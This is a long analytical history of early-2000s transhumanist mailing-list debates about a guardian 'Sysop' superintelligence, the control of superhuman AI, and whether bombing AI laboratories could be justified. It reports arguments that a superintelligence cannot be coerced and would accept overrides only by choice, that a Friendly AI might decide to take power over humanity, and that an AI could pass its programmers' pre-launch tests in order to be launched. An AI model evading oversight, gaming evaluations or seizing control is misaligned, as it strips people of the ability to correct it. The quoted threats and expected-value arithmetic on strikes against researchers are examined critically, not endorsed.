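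Yudkowsky replied that if this didn't happen in the first few hours, people would be safe forever. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be millions of years to the Sysop, which was "plenty of time to mutate beyond recognition". He meant this as a worry, but it partly supports Yudkowsky, because a mind that had kept its goals for a million years of its own time would have a longer record of stability than any government.

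He also wanted to know who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but decided that planning for one would cause more public anxiety than it was worth. This is a strange reason to leave out a safety device, and Yudkowsky had a better one. Both men agreed that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. If so, an override would work only as long as the Sysop accepted it.

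### A peace treaty for uploads

Yudkowsky also argued that den Otter's own plan would lead to a Sysop. Suppose *N* people upload at the same moment and attack turns out to be easier than defence. They fight until one of them has the whole solar system, so each has a 1/*N* chance of winning and otherwise dies. Alternatively, they build a Sysop that keeps the peace and gives each of them an equal share. Say that this works with probability *p* and that everyone dies if it fails. If the whole solar system is worth *V* times as much to a person as an equal share of it, the Sysop is the better bet when:

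*p* × *N* > *V*

Yudkowsky suggested a thousand uploads, a 30% chance that the Sysop would work and a 0.1% chance of winning the fight. With these numbers, the Sysop is better for anyone who values the whole solar system less than 300 times as much as a thousandth of it. Someone who valued it exactly a thousand times as much should fight, despite almost certainly dying. Yudkowsky ruled this out by saying that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. Den Otter replied that only a superintelligence could know that, and asked where the 30% had come from.

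The 30% was a guess, but the argument holds even if the true figure is much lower. If the solar system is worth only ten times as much as a thousandth of it, the Sysop is the better bet as long as its chance of success is above 1%. The weaker assumption is that the only alternative is a fight to the death. Den Otter suggested that the uploads might deter one another, as nuclear powers do, or find a cleverer solution.

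He did accept that a Sysop might be useful for a time, and said the main question was how intelligent it should be. Another member, sayke, wanted a very dumb one that did little more than manage the uploads. People could trust a simple machine more easily, but it would be guarding minds far cleverer than itself. Turney had found the same problem with monitors in 1991.

### Despots and constitutions

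In March 2001 Yudkowsky explained that nobody would program a superintelligence to be a Sysop. He was predicting that a Friendly superintelligence would choose the role, and that it would give it up if it found that the arrangement was unnecessary or had failed. This makes the guardian less rigid, but it also means that the builders can't tell people beforehand what kind of world they will live in.

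The Extropy Institute planned to discuss machine intelligence at its conference that June. The Foresight Institute's *Extro-5 Conference Coming in June* announced that it would take place in San Jose, with Kurzweil among the speakers. More (2001), in *EXTRO-5*, had proposed the theme "Machine intelligence: threat or opportunity?". The Future of Humanity Institute lists a talk by Sandberg at the conference, "Friendly Superintelligence".

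That August Brian Atkins asked the list what stable future there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. Sandberg answered, "Stable states are dead states." He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who can't rule well because he would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. He argued that a machine that gathered this information would have to process about as much as the whole society did, and to grow whenever anything else became more complex. People would have to limit growth or live inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

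Atkins expected the cost to be closer to that of electricity or government today. The Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its care. It could study each new thing once, store the result and send copies of itself wherever people went. This seems plausible for harm that one person can do alone, but less so for harm that comes from many people acting together, because a copy watching one of them would see only part of what is happening.

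Sandberg also thought that some threats might be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself. A simulation doesn't settle the matter, since a program that has behaved well for a million steps may behave differently on the next. But the Sysop might not have to determine in advance whether a program is dangerous. An operating system refuses forbidden requests as they arrive, without first proving that the program making them is harmless. The problem remains for harms made up of steps that each look innocent, such as buying the ingredients of a poison one at a time. To prevent these, the Sysop would have to work out what people were planning.

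Sandberg's alternative to a guardian was a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters would happen and countermeasures would emerge. If people spread out widely enough, some might survive a disaster that killed the rest. He admitted that this was "complex, messy and hard to analyse in detail". His approach works only if no technology is so quick and destructive that countermeasures come too late, and Sandberg himself said that the case for a Sysop depended on the opposite assumption. A hard takeoff would be too quick and destructive for countermeasures, so anyone who expected one had reason to side with Atkins.

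Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. But Americans can amend their constitution, while a Sysop would change only if it decided to. Atkins also told Sandberg that the Singularity Institute had removed almost all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier.

### Is absolute enforcement wrong in itself?

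The Sysop came up again in June 2002, when Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about who could legitimately decide humanity's future. Leitl trusted nobody with a decision on that scale, and he valued agreement among people because "none of the players is omnipotent". Yudkowsky replied that a group can make moral errors just as an individual can, and that a moral system is the same whether one mind or many put it into practice.

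Yudkowsky is right that the number of minds doesn't make a rule correct, but it does affect what happens when the rule is wrong. People who disagree with a government can resist it, leave, or wait for it to weaken, and nobody could do any of these things under a Sysop.

The next day Leitl explained that he objected to the enforcement of the rules, whatever the rules were. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", regardless of what the deity in charge was like. He argued that human agreements can adapt to new circumstances, and that strictly enforcing a fixed one would lead to stagnation.

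Yudkowsky asked, "Are the laws of physics intrinsically evil?" They constrain everyone absolutely, yet few people feel oppressed by them. He saw no moral difference between stopping a gunman with an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the error message worked better and frightened nobody. Modern societies try to abolish slavery by law and only partly succeed, and he asked what would be evil about making it physically impossible.

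Physics is a poor comparison because gravity doesn't carry out anyone's decision. The slavery example is much better, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose if slavery became impossible. Leitl's objection is stronger when people are unsure whether a rule is right. Under ordinary law, someone can break an unjust rule, accept the punishment and perhaps persuade others to change it. Americans who helped slaves escape were breaking the law, and a perfect enforcer of that law would have stopped them. So perfect enforcement seems dangerous because people make mistakes about rules, which is a more modest claim than that it is evil whatever the rule.

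To deal with the danger of mistakes, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn how people form and improve their moral views, rather than a fixed set of rules from its programmers. It could then correct errors the programmers had made. If that worked, the rules would not stagnate. But the AI would still decide when a rule needed correcting, which is the kind of control Leitl had objected to.

They did agree on one limit. Leitl distinguished a hard block, which physically stops an action, from a soft one, which changes a person's planning so that they never try it. Yudkowsky thought the hard block was fine and the soft one "entirely evil". A Sysop that had to prevent slow poisonings might need something in between, reading people's plans without altering them, but Yudkowsky didn't discuss whether that would be acceptable.

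By then Yudkowsky had stopped promoting the scenario and wished he had never raised it, because people kept confusing it with Friendly AI in general. A Friendly AI might be weaker than the people around it, or one of several equals. He still held that a seed AI had to be fit to rule alone if necessary, and that the choice should be left to it. "You're certainly making a decision by making an entity which does that decision," Leitl had written. Leitl's point seems right, even if the programmers have no idea what the entity will choose. The previous year, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had written that he expected a Friendly AI to decide to acquire the power, and saw no good reason for it to hold back if power corrupts only humans.

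Finney thought both men were getting ahead of themselves. He saw little evidence that AI research was on track to succeed, and mentioned recent publicity about Cyc, an AI project he considered a massive failure.

### Earthweb

Marc Stiegler's novel *Earthweb* describes a worldwide network in which people bet money on the answers to hard questions. Bokov borrowed the name for a broader mix of discussion sites, online markets and email that would develop into an entity of its own. In September 2000 Bokov agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could do everything an Earthweb could do and more. But he argued that an Earthweb would be easier to build, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a technological disaster.

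Yudkowsky accepted that an Earthweb could think in ways that no person can, with thousands of experts building on one another's best insights. He called it transhuman but not superintelligent, because each idea would still have to fit in one human mind. He suspected that its first suggestion would be to build an AI.

Yudkowsky was less willing to call an Earthweb friendly. It would take its goals from people, so it wouldn't adopt a goal that no person had, such as counting grains of sand. But people's goals conflict, and a network that did what most people wanted could be very unfriendly to the rest. He wrote that an Earthweb would be "only as friendly as it is smart", and expected the first versions to consist of "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume".

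Betting is supposed to correct for this, because people who bet badly lose money and so have less influence in the next round. It works if there is a next round, with similar questions whose answers become known. Yudkowsky doubted that bets about Friendly AI would meet this condition. Someone who bets that an AI will kill everyone can't collect the winnings. He suggested that an Earthweb might do better if it broke each question into its assumptions and steps, and had people discuss and bet on those.

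Samantha Atkins defended the Earthweb as closer to people's existing situation. She thought an intelligence made of linked human minds would be more likely to understand and empathise with humans, and that it could leave fast or highly technical decisions to software. Doing so would make the Earthweb more capable, but it would also weaken Bokov's claim that an Earthweb is friendly by definition, because fewer of the Earthweb's goals would come from people as software made more of the decisions.

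She asked why Yudkowsky called a superintelligence "solid" when all he had was "a lot of theory" and good intentions. People know only what goes into an AI at the beginning. She also objected to a small team working in private on everyone else's behalf, and thought that a Protector might make people less motivated to improve themselves.

Bokov couldn't see why an Earthweb's decisions would be harder to enforce than a Sysop's. If people could build a "MatterOS", an operating system for matter, it could enforce the result of a market or vote as well as it could enforce the will of one AI. Yudkowsky replied that programmers couldn't yet secure the Java sandbox, which confines downloaded programs in a web browser, so they had no chance of securing a solar system. He argued that the MatterOS would need to be superintelligent, or someone would write a superintelligence that took it over. If he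 was right, the voters would be giving orders to a mind much more capable than their own, and they would be safe only if its designers had made it want to obey.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that there wasn't enough time. He thought the beliefs of a whole planet had too much inertia to change before the Singularity, and he had been more interested in changing them when he expected it in 2030. An Earthweb could be useful, in his view, but only as a "way-station" to a Sysop. His objection about time depends heavily on when the Singularity was due. In March he had told den Otter that a seed AI with Sysop instructions before 2015 was "a realistic possibility", but nobody had built one by then. People had many more years to try an Earthweb than he allowed for, although his doubts about prejudice and about securing the MatterOS don't depend on any date.

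### Becoming the superior species

In the same thread Jason Joel Thompson proposed that "*We* should become the AI". He wanted engineers to design an AI for which improving people would be easier, or more profitable, than leaving them behind. Turney had considered fusing one person with one machine, but Thompson and others were thinking of humanity in general.

Molloy thought the process had already begun with artificial limbs and titanium hips. He quoted Kurzweil's forecast that tiny robots placed beside the brain's connections could feed it a convincing virtual world, and he looked forward to a hybrid species of human and robot, far more intelligent than biological humans. He asked why those who became gods should see everyone else as anything but "a feature of the landscape", and answered that godly intelligence includes compassion. But in the same post he wrote that humanity had fought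 five thousand wars in three thousand years, and that "*we* consider half the human race a feature of the landscape". The first hybrids would come from this same species, so by his own evidence the people they left behind would have good reason to worry.

Samantha Atkins hoped that people would enhance themselves and learn to live together as they did. She noted that Yudkowsky expected greater intelligence to make moral questions clearer, and asked why it shouldn't do the same for humans. Yudkowsky could answer that an enhanced human might see what was right and still have the evolved motives that lead people to abuse power.

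Enhancing humans has an advantage if many people improve at about the same speed, because none of them gets far enough ahead to rule the others. But machines are probably quicker to improve than brains, so enhancement would come first only if it needed much less progress than AI does, or if somebody held AI back.

Leitl wanted to speed up the alternatives and hold AI back. He favoured uploading because it would let people think as fast as machines and meet any runaway AI "as meaningful players". According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once sketched in a private chat how this might happen. A small group of uploads would refuse to enhance themselves, scan a few million people, scatter them in suspended form across the solar system and only then remove the brakes. Leitl later called the scenario idiotic and said he had no specific plan. He still thought uploading could come first if people advanced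 the alternatives and prevented anyone from completing a seed AI, which would mean policing AI research everywhere. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have enough computing power to run millions of uploads without someone using the computers "lying around in the basement" to create an AI.

Even if uploading came first, it would leave some people behind. Leitl accepted that those who refused to upload might end up as "godfood", though he said they would have made an informed choice without being coerced. Den Otter thought it might be logical for any ascending mind to erase the rest of humanity. People who stayed ordinary humans would therefore depend on the goodwill of former humans, just as they would depend on a Sysop's goals or on the majority in an Earthweb. None of the three proposals gives them a way to take power back from whoever holds it.

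Sayke asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peace treaty himself. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't trust you," and added that he could not read sayke's source code and would probably distrust it even if he could. He was more willing to trust a machine that engineers had designed for the job, and thought that anyone able to build a seed AI could probably get it right. But reading a mind's code helps only if the reader can tell what the mind will become. When Leitl pressed him on this in September 2000, Yudkowsky said that he did not propose to predict how the AI's core would grow, and that "All else being equal, it should be friendly."

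## Whether control would have to rest on force, 2000 to 2002

The worry is about machines far stronger than people, which people couldn't beat in a fight. Turney's brute force, the threat to kill a disobedient machine, is therefore of little use once a superintelligence exists. In September 2000 Molloy said that a robot would be his because he had bought it. Leitl asked how anyone could own something significantly smarter than themselves, and answered, "It owns you, not you it."

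Force could still work before a seed AI takes off, while it is a program running on somebody's computers that police or soldiers can destroy. But anyone who wants to rely on force would also have to consider using it on the programmers, who have harmed nobody yet and probably believe they are doing good.

The need for force depends on how fast AI would rise. Leitl and Yudkowsky both expected a fast rise. Yudkowsky remembered defending the idea of rapid self-enhancement alone against "the legions of Hansonians", the list members who shared Robin Hanson's doubts, and Leitl told him that the Hansonians were very probably wrong. Both men therefore thought people would have only a short time to stop a bad project, but they disagreed about whether anyone should use that time.

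### What Leitl proposed

Leitl began by proposing regulation when Molloy asked him on 29 September whether the law should stop roboticists from making robots that are too smart. He would regulate programs that use simulated evolution to rewrite machine instructions, enforce the rules more strictly as computers became more powerful, and outlaw projects that spread such work over home computers. Laboratories would have to stay permanently offline, let data in but never out, and destroy old hard drives on the premises with thermite. He said these rules would contain infectious code that researchers produced along the way, but not an AI. He wanted similar rules for engineered pathogens and self-copying nanomachines, which he thought people should study far from Earth, somewhere they could quickly drop into the Sun.

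He didn't know whether any of this would be enough, but it would buy time. He ended the post by threatening that if he knew someone was about to build a superhuman AI or grey goo "before we're ready for it", despite a universal moratorium, he would "nuke him without a second thought".

A member who signed as CYMM said it wouldn't work. Nobody had used such methods even against drug producers in the Andes, and AI programmers would be harder to find. They might be 20,000 or so students working in dormitories and living rooms worldwide. They would disguise and encrypt their programs, and would come to see their work as a religion. CYMM expected a "dirty, Vietnam-style war".

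Leitl accepted that he couldn't stop all of them. He hoped that severe penalties would deter some, and that network operators could spot a spreading program by its traffic and slow it down. He wanted to reduce what he called the "nucleation frequency", by analogy with a crystal that grows from a single seed. This is a reasonable answer to CYMM, because a law that doesn't catch everyone can still cause a long delay, though it would probably stop the careful programmers first. To use invented figures, suppose that 20,000 programmers each have a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any given year. On average, somebody succeeds after about five years. If the law stops nine in ten of them, the average wait is about fifty years.

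In the same post Leitl again threatened to "literally nuke individual facilities" that posed a convincing threat, and he thought this should be standard procedure. He compared himself to the Peacers, who suppress dangerous technology in Vinge's fiction. This time he didn't mention a moratorium. Without one, a strike would be an attack by whoever had the bomb rather than the enforcement of a rule everybody had been told about. Leitl wrote that he didn't like where the logic was leading, and that there must be "a more constructive way out".

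### Yudkowsky's defence of the engineers

Yudkowsky quoted the version without the moratorium. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people running the facilities. He asked whether Leitl, who he said could not have written the program himself, would still bomb them if they understood enough to have created an AI, had put considerable effort into making it friendly, and believed the chances were as good as they would ever get.

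Yudkowsky thought people need voting and laws for decisions they make repeatedly, because they have to go on living together. But they would create the first superintelligence only once. He expected one group to build one mind that would bring about the Singularity, whatever policy anyone adopted. He considered this an engineering problem and thought the best available solution was to trust the engineer. He thought more politics and coercion would make a good outcome less likely. He said he would trust people other than himself, including Drexler.

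Less than an hour later Yudkowsky added a correction. Good intentions were not enough without competence, and he wasn't "screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever built the first AI. But he thought that any system of coercion would make the situation worse. (More than twenty years later, he would himself call for governments to enforce limits on AI.)

The builders know their own program best, and an outsider who doesn't understand it may be a poor judge of whether it is dangerous. But someone can know how to make a mind intelligent without knowing how to make it kind, especially if they bred it by simulated evolution, as Leitl expected. If ten teams could finish an AI and nine decide that it is too dangerous, the tenth will go ahead, so the team that everyone has to trust is likely to be the most optimistic one. And if people can make a decision only once, they can't correct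 it afterwards, which seems to be a reason for more outside checks. Leitl wanted anyone considering a strike to get second, third and fourth opinions first, which would also be good advice for anyone considering a launch.

Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had refused a week earlier to trust an Earthweb because the public could be emotional, but would now trust a few researchers because scientists are benevolent. He accused Yudkowsky of imposing a choice that people would not make for themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think scientists were much better than anyone else. He expected good intentions from perhaps 80% of AI scientists and 70% of people in the street. He might also trust a mature Earthweb to make one decision, but he said "we'd be doomed" if people had to trust a thousand teams to build a thousand AIs.

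The 80% figure is less reassuring than Yudkowsky seems to have intended. It leaves a one in five chance that a given scientist does not have good intentions, and one who does may still be incompetent. Members of a team can restrain one another, but the risk is still large when everybody's life is at stake.

On 2 October Yudkowsky gave a better reason for trust. By the time the programmers were ready for the final step, he said, they would have seen whether the AI twisted their suggestions, whether it gave friendly answers in ambiguous cases, and whether it had stayed friendly through at least one unaided change to its own design. If it was clearly more altruistic than they were, and understood altruism better, he saw no reason to hold back. Tests like these could reduce the risk a great deal, and outsiders could check the results. However, they are good evidence only if the AI would behave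 the same way after the launch, and an AI that wanted its programmers to launch it would have a reason to pass them.

### Counting lives

Leitl's main argument compared the consequences of two mistakes. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October, Leitl wrote that if he was wrong, the result would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", while if the researchers were wrong, the dead would fill planets across millions of light years. He thought these odds sounded good.

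Nobody in the thread did the arithmetic, so the figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that six billion people are alive, as in 2000, and that a strike on an AI project kills 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the project would otherwise kill everyone, and assume for now that the strike is certain to prevent this. On average, the strike saves more lives than it takes if:

*p* × 6,000,000,000 > 1,000

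This is true whenever *p* is above about one in six million, so almost any serious worry would seem to justify a strike. Even if a nuclear weapon killed 100,000 people, the threshold would be only one in 60,000.

But a country whose laboratory has been bombed may well retaliate. If there is a 1% chance that the strike starts a war that kills 100 million people, the war adds a million expected deaths, a thousand times as many as the strike itself would cause. That raises the threshold to about one in 6,000. Leitl would need a bomb mainly when a government protected the project and the police would not close it, which is also when the risk of war is greatest.

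The strike also may not prevent the disaster, so let *q* be the chance that it does. Another team could finish the same work a year after the building is destroyed, so *q* could be small even if the bomb is very accurate. If *q* is one in ten, *p* has to be ten times as high as before, or about one in 600.

Yudkowsky's reply makes a much bigger difference. He told Leitl that if the strike was a mistake, grey goo might wipe out the planet. Yudkowsky thought a friendly superintelligence was the best protection against nanotechnology, so a strike that delayed one would leave people exposed for longer. Let *g* be the extra risk of extinction that the delay causes. If we ignore the victims of the strike and the war, who add only about one in 6,000 to the threshold, the strike is the better choice if:

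*p* × *q* > *g*

The six billion lives cancel out because they are at stake whether or not anyone strikes, so the contrast between a few researchers and the whole of humanity, which made Leitl's odds sound good, no longer favours him. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of killing everyone and the strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth it if the delay adds 5 points of risk but makes things worse if the delay adds 15. Yudkowsky wasn't relying on a low *p* either, since in March he had suggested, for the sake of argument, that a Sysop had a 30% chance of working. The two men disagreed mainly about *g* and *q*, and neither had a way to measure them.

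Leitl could avoid the cancellation if a runaway AI would kill aliens too, whereas grey goo would presumably stay on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that if one small planet could do so much damage, and that many aliens were in range, one of them would already have done the same to us. Leitl answered that the destruction might already be on its way. If it travels at close to the speed of light, nobody sees it coming, and no victims survive to report it. He was right that our survival so far proves little, but protecting hypothetical aliens seems a poor reason to bomb a laboratory.

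He also said that he would strike anyone who was credibly developing grey goo. This would reduce *g*, but every further strike adds a risk of error and war. The policy also fitted badly with Leitl's interests. When he mentioned that he was more interested in molecular circuitry, Yudkowsky asked whether he hadn't just said that someone should bomb those laboratories.

Leitl answered on 4 October that recombinant DNA can save a sick girl from leukaemia or give her Ebola. Molecular circuitry also had two uses, since it was necessary for uploading but would be very useful for building a superhuman AI. He thought it irresponsible to build the AI before uploads existed. A country that saw its rival building molecular computers might not be able to tell whether the rival was planning uploads or an AI, so the technology Leitl needed for his preferred future could make him a target.

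### Finney's five assumptions

On 2 October Finney listed what Leitl had to assume in order to get from someone breeding a self-enhancing AI to the end of the world:

- The process produces an AI at all.
- The AI doesn't hit a bottleneck as it improves itself.
- It wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- This is a bad thing.

Finney had some doubt about each of these. The complexity of a brain might grow faster than its intelligence, so a smarter brain would find it harder to see how to improve itself. The AI might find humans useful, as in Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*, where superintelligences run the Earth from behind the scenes. He also wrote that "super-intelligence is not omnipotence," and saw plenty of evidence in history and evolution that the more intelligent side doesn't always win.

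Molloy thought the bottleneck made no sense, since a smarter brain is better at working out how to improve itself. But a smarter brain is also more complicated to improve, so the result depends on whether its ability or its complexity grows faster. Molloy suggested testing this with experiments. That is good advice for weak programs, but it doesn't address Leitl's worry that one of the experiments would succeed.

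The first four assumptions all have to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each has an even chance, given the ones before it, *p* is one in 16, or about 6%. If each has only a one in ten chance, *p* is one in 10,000. That is still far above the threshold of one in six million, though below the threshold of one in 6,000 that allows for a war. So Finney's list makes *p* smaller but does not by itself defeat the argument for a strike. To get *p* low enough, a doubter would have to be extremely confident that at least one of the assumptions is false.

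The list weakens the case for a strike more when delay is also dangerous, because *p* then has to outweigh another risk of extinction. Someone who puts *p* at 6% and *q* at one half expects a strike to remove a 3% risk, so they should order it only if they are confident that the delay would add less than 3%.

Finney himself drew a different lesson. He wrote that people can imagine a future so intensely and in such detail that they forget how many other possibilities there are, and that anyone contemplating a strike would have to be "awfully sure". This is a good objection to using the arithmetic as a rule, because nobody in 2000 could tell a risk of one in 600 from one in six million. Anyone frightened of a project could always find a number that justified bombing it.

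Finney mentioned his fifth assumption without insisting on it. He saw a difference between grey goo destroying humanity and a curious, exploring new form of life replacing it, and thought the second "may not be entirely evil". Samantha Atkins answered that humans are already a curious, exploring form of life, and that it would be "as bad as it gets" for all their dreams to end in something that destroyed humanity instead of transforming it. Leitl took it as an axiom that whatever ends an enjoyable existence is evil. Hanson replied to him on 9 October that if one thing must die for another to be born, it isn't obvious which to prefer. None of this changes the calculation much. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that our replacement would be no loss should halve the expected harm, but the case is strong enough to remain strong after that.

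In the same exchange Leitl recommended caution until people knew how fast AIs would grow. Hanson found it "hard to argue against caution", though he expected the growth to be slow.

### If anyone may strike

Yudkowsky also objected on moral grounds, arguing that if Leitl killed researchers he considered dangerous and was mistaken, he would have committed deliberate murder. And if Leitl had a right to kill such researchers, so did everyone else. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl on the spot for slowing down AI in favour of nanotechnology. He asked whether a world that dealt with new technology this way would do better than a nonviolent one.

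Leitl accepted most of this. He wrote that errors were unavoidable, and that anyone in a position to act has to decide, since doing nothing is also a decision. In his view, everybody was free to do anything they liked, and the question was whether they could. He had worked in an animal research facility himself, and had decided that the odds were worth the risks. He didn't think modified crops could do damage anywhere near the scale he had in mind, and he had never said that he was exempt from attack.

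His position is consistent, but when Yudkowsky asked about results, he said only that he didn't know. There is reason to expect bad ones. Suppose a hundred governments and armed groups each have a 1% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a laboratory threatens the world and attacking it. The chance that at least one of them attacks a harmless laboratory in a given year is then about 63%.

Leitl's original proposal, with a universal moratorium, avoids much of this problem. A single authority could make the decision, and researchers would know the rules beforehand. Police use force without giving everyone else the right to do the same. Yudkowsky's claim that anyone could assert the same right would therefore not apply to a moratorium, though his claim that coercion makes matters worse still would.

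Leitl told Samantha Atkins that he did not propose relinquishment, which he thought could not last. He wanted only "culling of the most dangerous branches" while humanity passed through a limited period of vulnerability. On 5 October Atkins replied that she didn't think he was a monster, but that frightened people reach conclusions that have nasty consequences and don't get them what they want. She said culling would itself be dangerous unless people had a clear idea of where they wanted to go and the public supported it. She also doubted that anyone could say when the vulnerable period would end, since people would remain vulnerable until everyone had a safe backup copy.

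She didn't reject all safeguards, but she wanted to exhaust positive means first and to keep research open enough for others to notice a dangerous line of work early. Yudkowsky had claimed that coercion might lower the odds, without explaining how. Her remark about openness suggests an explanation. Researchers who are afraid of a bomb will hide their work, so nobody outside can point out their mistakes.

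Leitl suggested another form of force, a screening programme that would identify brilliant but pathological people early and lock them up. He joked that the idea would show how "truly evil" he was. Atkins answered that it would not work, because people with nothing wrong with them also make extremely dangerous decisions without foreseeing the consequences. This seems right, and Leitl had more reason than most to agree, since the engineers he was arguing with meant well.

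He did look for alternatives to violence. He compared humanity to six billion eggs about to hatch in one basket, and wanted people to settle beyond Earth. This would require cheap launches into orbit, portable ecologies and large machines that could copy themselves. He thought such settlements would make humanity fairly safe from grey goo and engineered diseases, but not from a superintelligence. They therefore would not replace force in the case that worried him most.

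Leitl also said that the dangerous technologies were several decades away and that nobody on the list was in charge of anything, so they could keep an open mind. He would drop a solution if it was stupid, but not just because it was unpopular. The next day he said the logic had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". By 4 October he was ready to agree to disagree with Yudkowsky, and hoped both of them were wrong.

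### De Garis and the Artilect War

Leitl compared the two mistakes as if the researchers would simply die. Hugo de Garis, a former theoretical physicist who built "artificial brains", expected them to fight back. He called a godlike machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and predicted that humanity would split between Cosmists, who would favour building one, and Terrans, who would oppose it.

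De Garis had been making this forecast for years. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, reported it to the list from a *Wired* interview. De Garis then expected the Cosmists to escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans. By September 1999, he was calling a war that would kill billions before the end of the century "almost inevitable", in a statement that *Artilects & stuff* passed on to the list.

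In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) described how the war would start. People would buy household robots, replace them with cleverer ones every few years, and notice that the gap between the robots' intelligence and their own was closing. The United States and China would each fear that the other was building more intelligent soldiers, so neither would stop. The Terrans would argue that nobody could be certain how artilects would treat humans, and that the only way to avoid all risk was never to build them. If the Cosmists went ahead anyway, the Terrans would think it justifiable to kill a few hundred or even a few million of them to save billions of people.

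This is Leitl's argument on a larger scale. In a shorter essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) added that the Cosmists would see the attack coming and defend themselves. He estimated that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century. Extending the trend to late twenty-first-century weapons, he estimated billions of deaths, or "gigadeath". He said he lay awake trying to find a realistic way out and had not found one.

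If he was right about the war, the Terrans would have much less reason to attack. In the example with six billion people, a strike that was certain to start a war killing three billion would save lives on average only if the project had a more than 50% chance of killing everyone. If the strike had a 10% chance of starting that war, the threshold would still be 5%. Terrans might attack anyway, because someone who cares about future generations may accept terrible losses in a war with survivors to prevent extinction. But they would need far more evidence against a project than Leitl's comparison implies.

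De Garis had little evidence for the size of the war or of the two camps. A graph of past deaths can't be extended a hundred years into the future with any confidence, and no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. He relied on votes at his lectures to estimate the size of the camps. He had expected about 10% of the audience to side with the Cosmists, but usually 40% to 60% did. Raising a hand doesn't commit anyone to a side in a war, though, and people who go to lectures about godlike machines may not be typical of the public. If 90% of the public were Terrans, they could probably settle the dispute by passing a law.

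His forecast also assumes a much slower rise than Leitl's. The two camps would need years to form, as people watched robots improve and chose sides before anyone built an artilect. After a hard takeoff, the dispute over whether to build one would be moot. A slow rise would give governments time to agree on limits, but it might not end the disagreement, because people could not predict an artilect's behavior from decades of experience with household robots.

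De Garis rejected the hope that people could avoid the conflict by becoming artilects themselves. He thought this would work only if everyone changed at the same speed. He calculated that a grain of sugar could in principle hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. A mother who added one to her baby's brain would therefore have an artilect that looked like a baby. He expected the Terrans to hate such people as much as the machines, and to be more frightened of them because they would be hard to recognise.

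Hugo de Garis admitted that he was publicly a Terran who wanted to raise the alarm but privately a Cosmist, because he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if nobody ever built an artilect. He asked readers to imagine a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger. There would have been no Einstein or Beethoven. The example shows that a great deal can be lost when evolution stops. It is a weaker argument for risking human lives, since bacteria don't care whether they die, and they survived the evolution of larger life.

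De Garis carried on with his own research, arguing that the machines would be useful for thirty or forty years before they became dangerous. In June, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that de Garis and Joy made portentous statements as if they enjoyed appearing in front of television cameras, and that nothing they did suggested they really cared about preventing the disasters they predicted. This judgement is harsh, because both men were at least trying to start a public debate, but de Garis's admission that he went on building brains makes it easier to understand.

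### Force in self-defence

On 8 September 2001 Samantha Atkins asked what Sandberg would recommend if people who opposed the existence of posthumans used force to prevent it. He had just written that he did not support philosophers or posthumans who used force to bring about their ideas.

Sandberg replied on 11 September, a few hours after the attacks on New York and Washington. He believed that nobody should be the first to use force, and that coercion was both wrong and an inefficient way to spread ideas. "A stone is not an argument," he wrote, adding that people who start accepting stones as arguments end up with burning skyscrapers. But he would learn to dodge stones, find shields and, if necessary, throw the stones back. He considered killing a last resort that only self-defence could justify.

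By this rule, Cosmists could defend themselves against a Terran attack, but it is less clear whether Terrans could attack first. An AI programmer isn't attacking anybody. Neither is someone who keeps dynamite in a block of flats, yet most people would let the police break down that person's door. They would be much less willing to let the police shoot if breaking down the door was enough. So self-defence might justify some force against a reckless project if the danger was close and nothing gentler would work. In a hard takeoff, the project looks harmless until it takes off, so these conditions may not be met until it is too late for a strike to succeed.

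Atkins also asked whether Sandberg would let ordinary humans keep trying to wipe one another out, or put them in a simulated world until they grew up. Sandberg answered that people have a right to their own views, however stupid or malicious, but not to kill others, so it would be right to step in and try to end their wars. He would encourage good behaviour with rewards and disincentives, but he didn't think he would be entitled to use force on people or alter their minds, even if he were a posthuman superintelligence. If someone ignored these incentives and kept killing, Sandberg would have to either defend the victims by force, and so accept part of what a Sysop does, or leave them with little protection.

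### The window of vulnerability

In March 2002, in reply to a question about Friendly AI, Leitl restated his position without mentioning bombs. He opposed building a "supercritical" seed, one that could set off runaway self-improvement, during a "window of high vulnerability". He did not oppose AI as such, which he considered inevitable in the long run. He wanted protective measures, such as enhancing people, and "offensive" ones that dealt with how an AI might emerge or be created.

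If AI is inevitable, force can't remove the risk, and it helps only if the AI eventually built is safer than the one that was stopped. Suppose that a project today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that the project which finally succeeds, after people have had time to prepare, has a 15% chance. Bombing the first project's laboratory would then lower the risk by at most five percentage points, minus any other dangers added by the delay. It would gain nothing if people didn't use the extra years to prepare.

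Leitl's own description makes it hard to see when the window would close. He wrote that people would be extremely vulnerable as long as considerable numbers of them thought at ordinary human speed and depended on the Earth's ecosystem. Those people would include everyone who refused to upload, and he had said earlier that he didn't want to coerce them. If enough people refused, somebody would have to keep policing AI research for as long as they lived on Earth.

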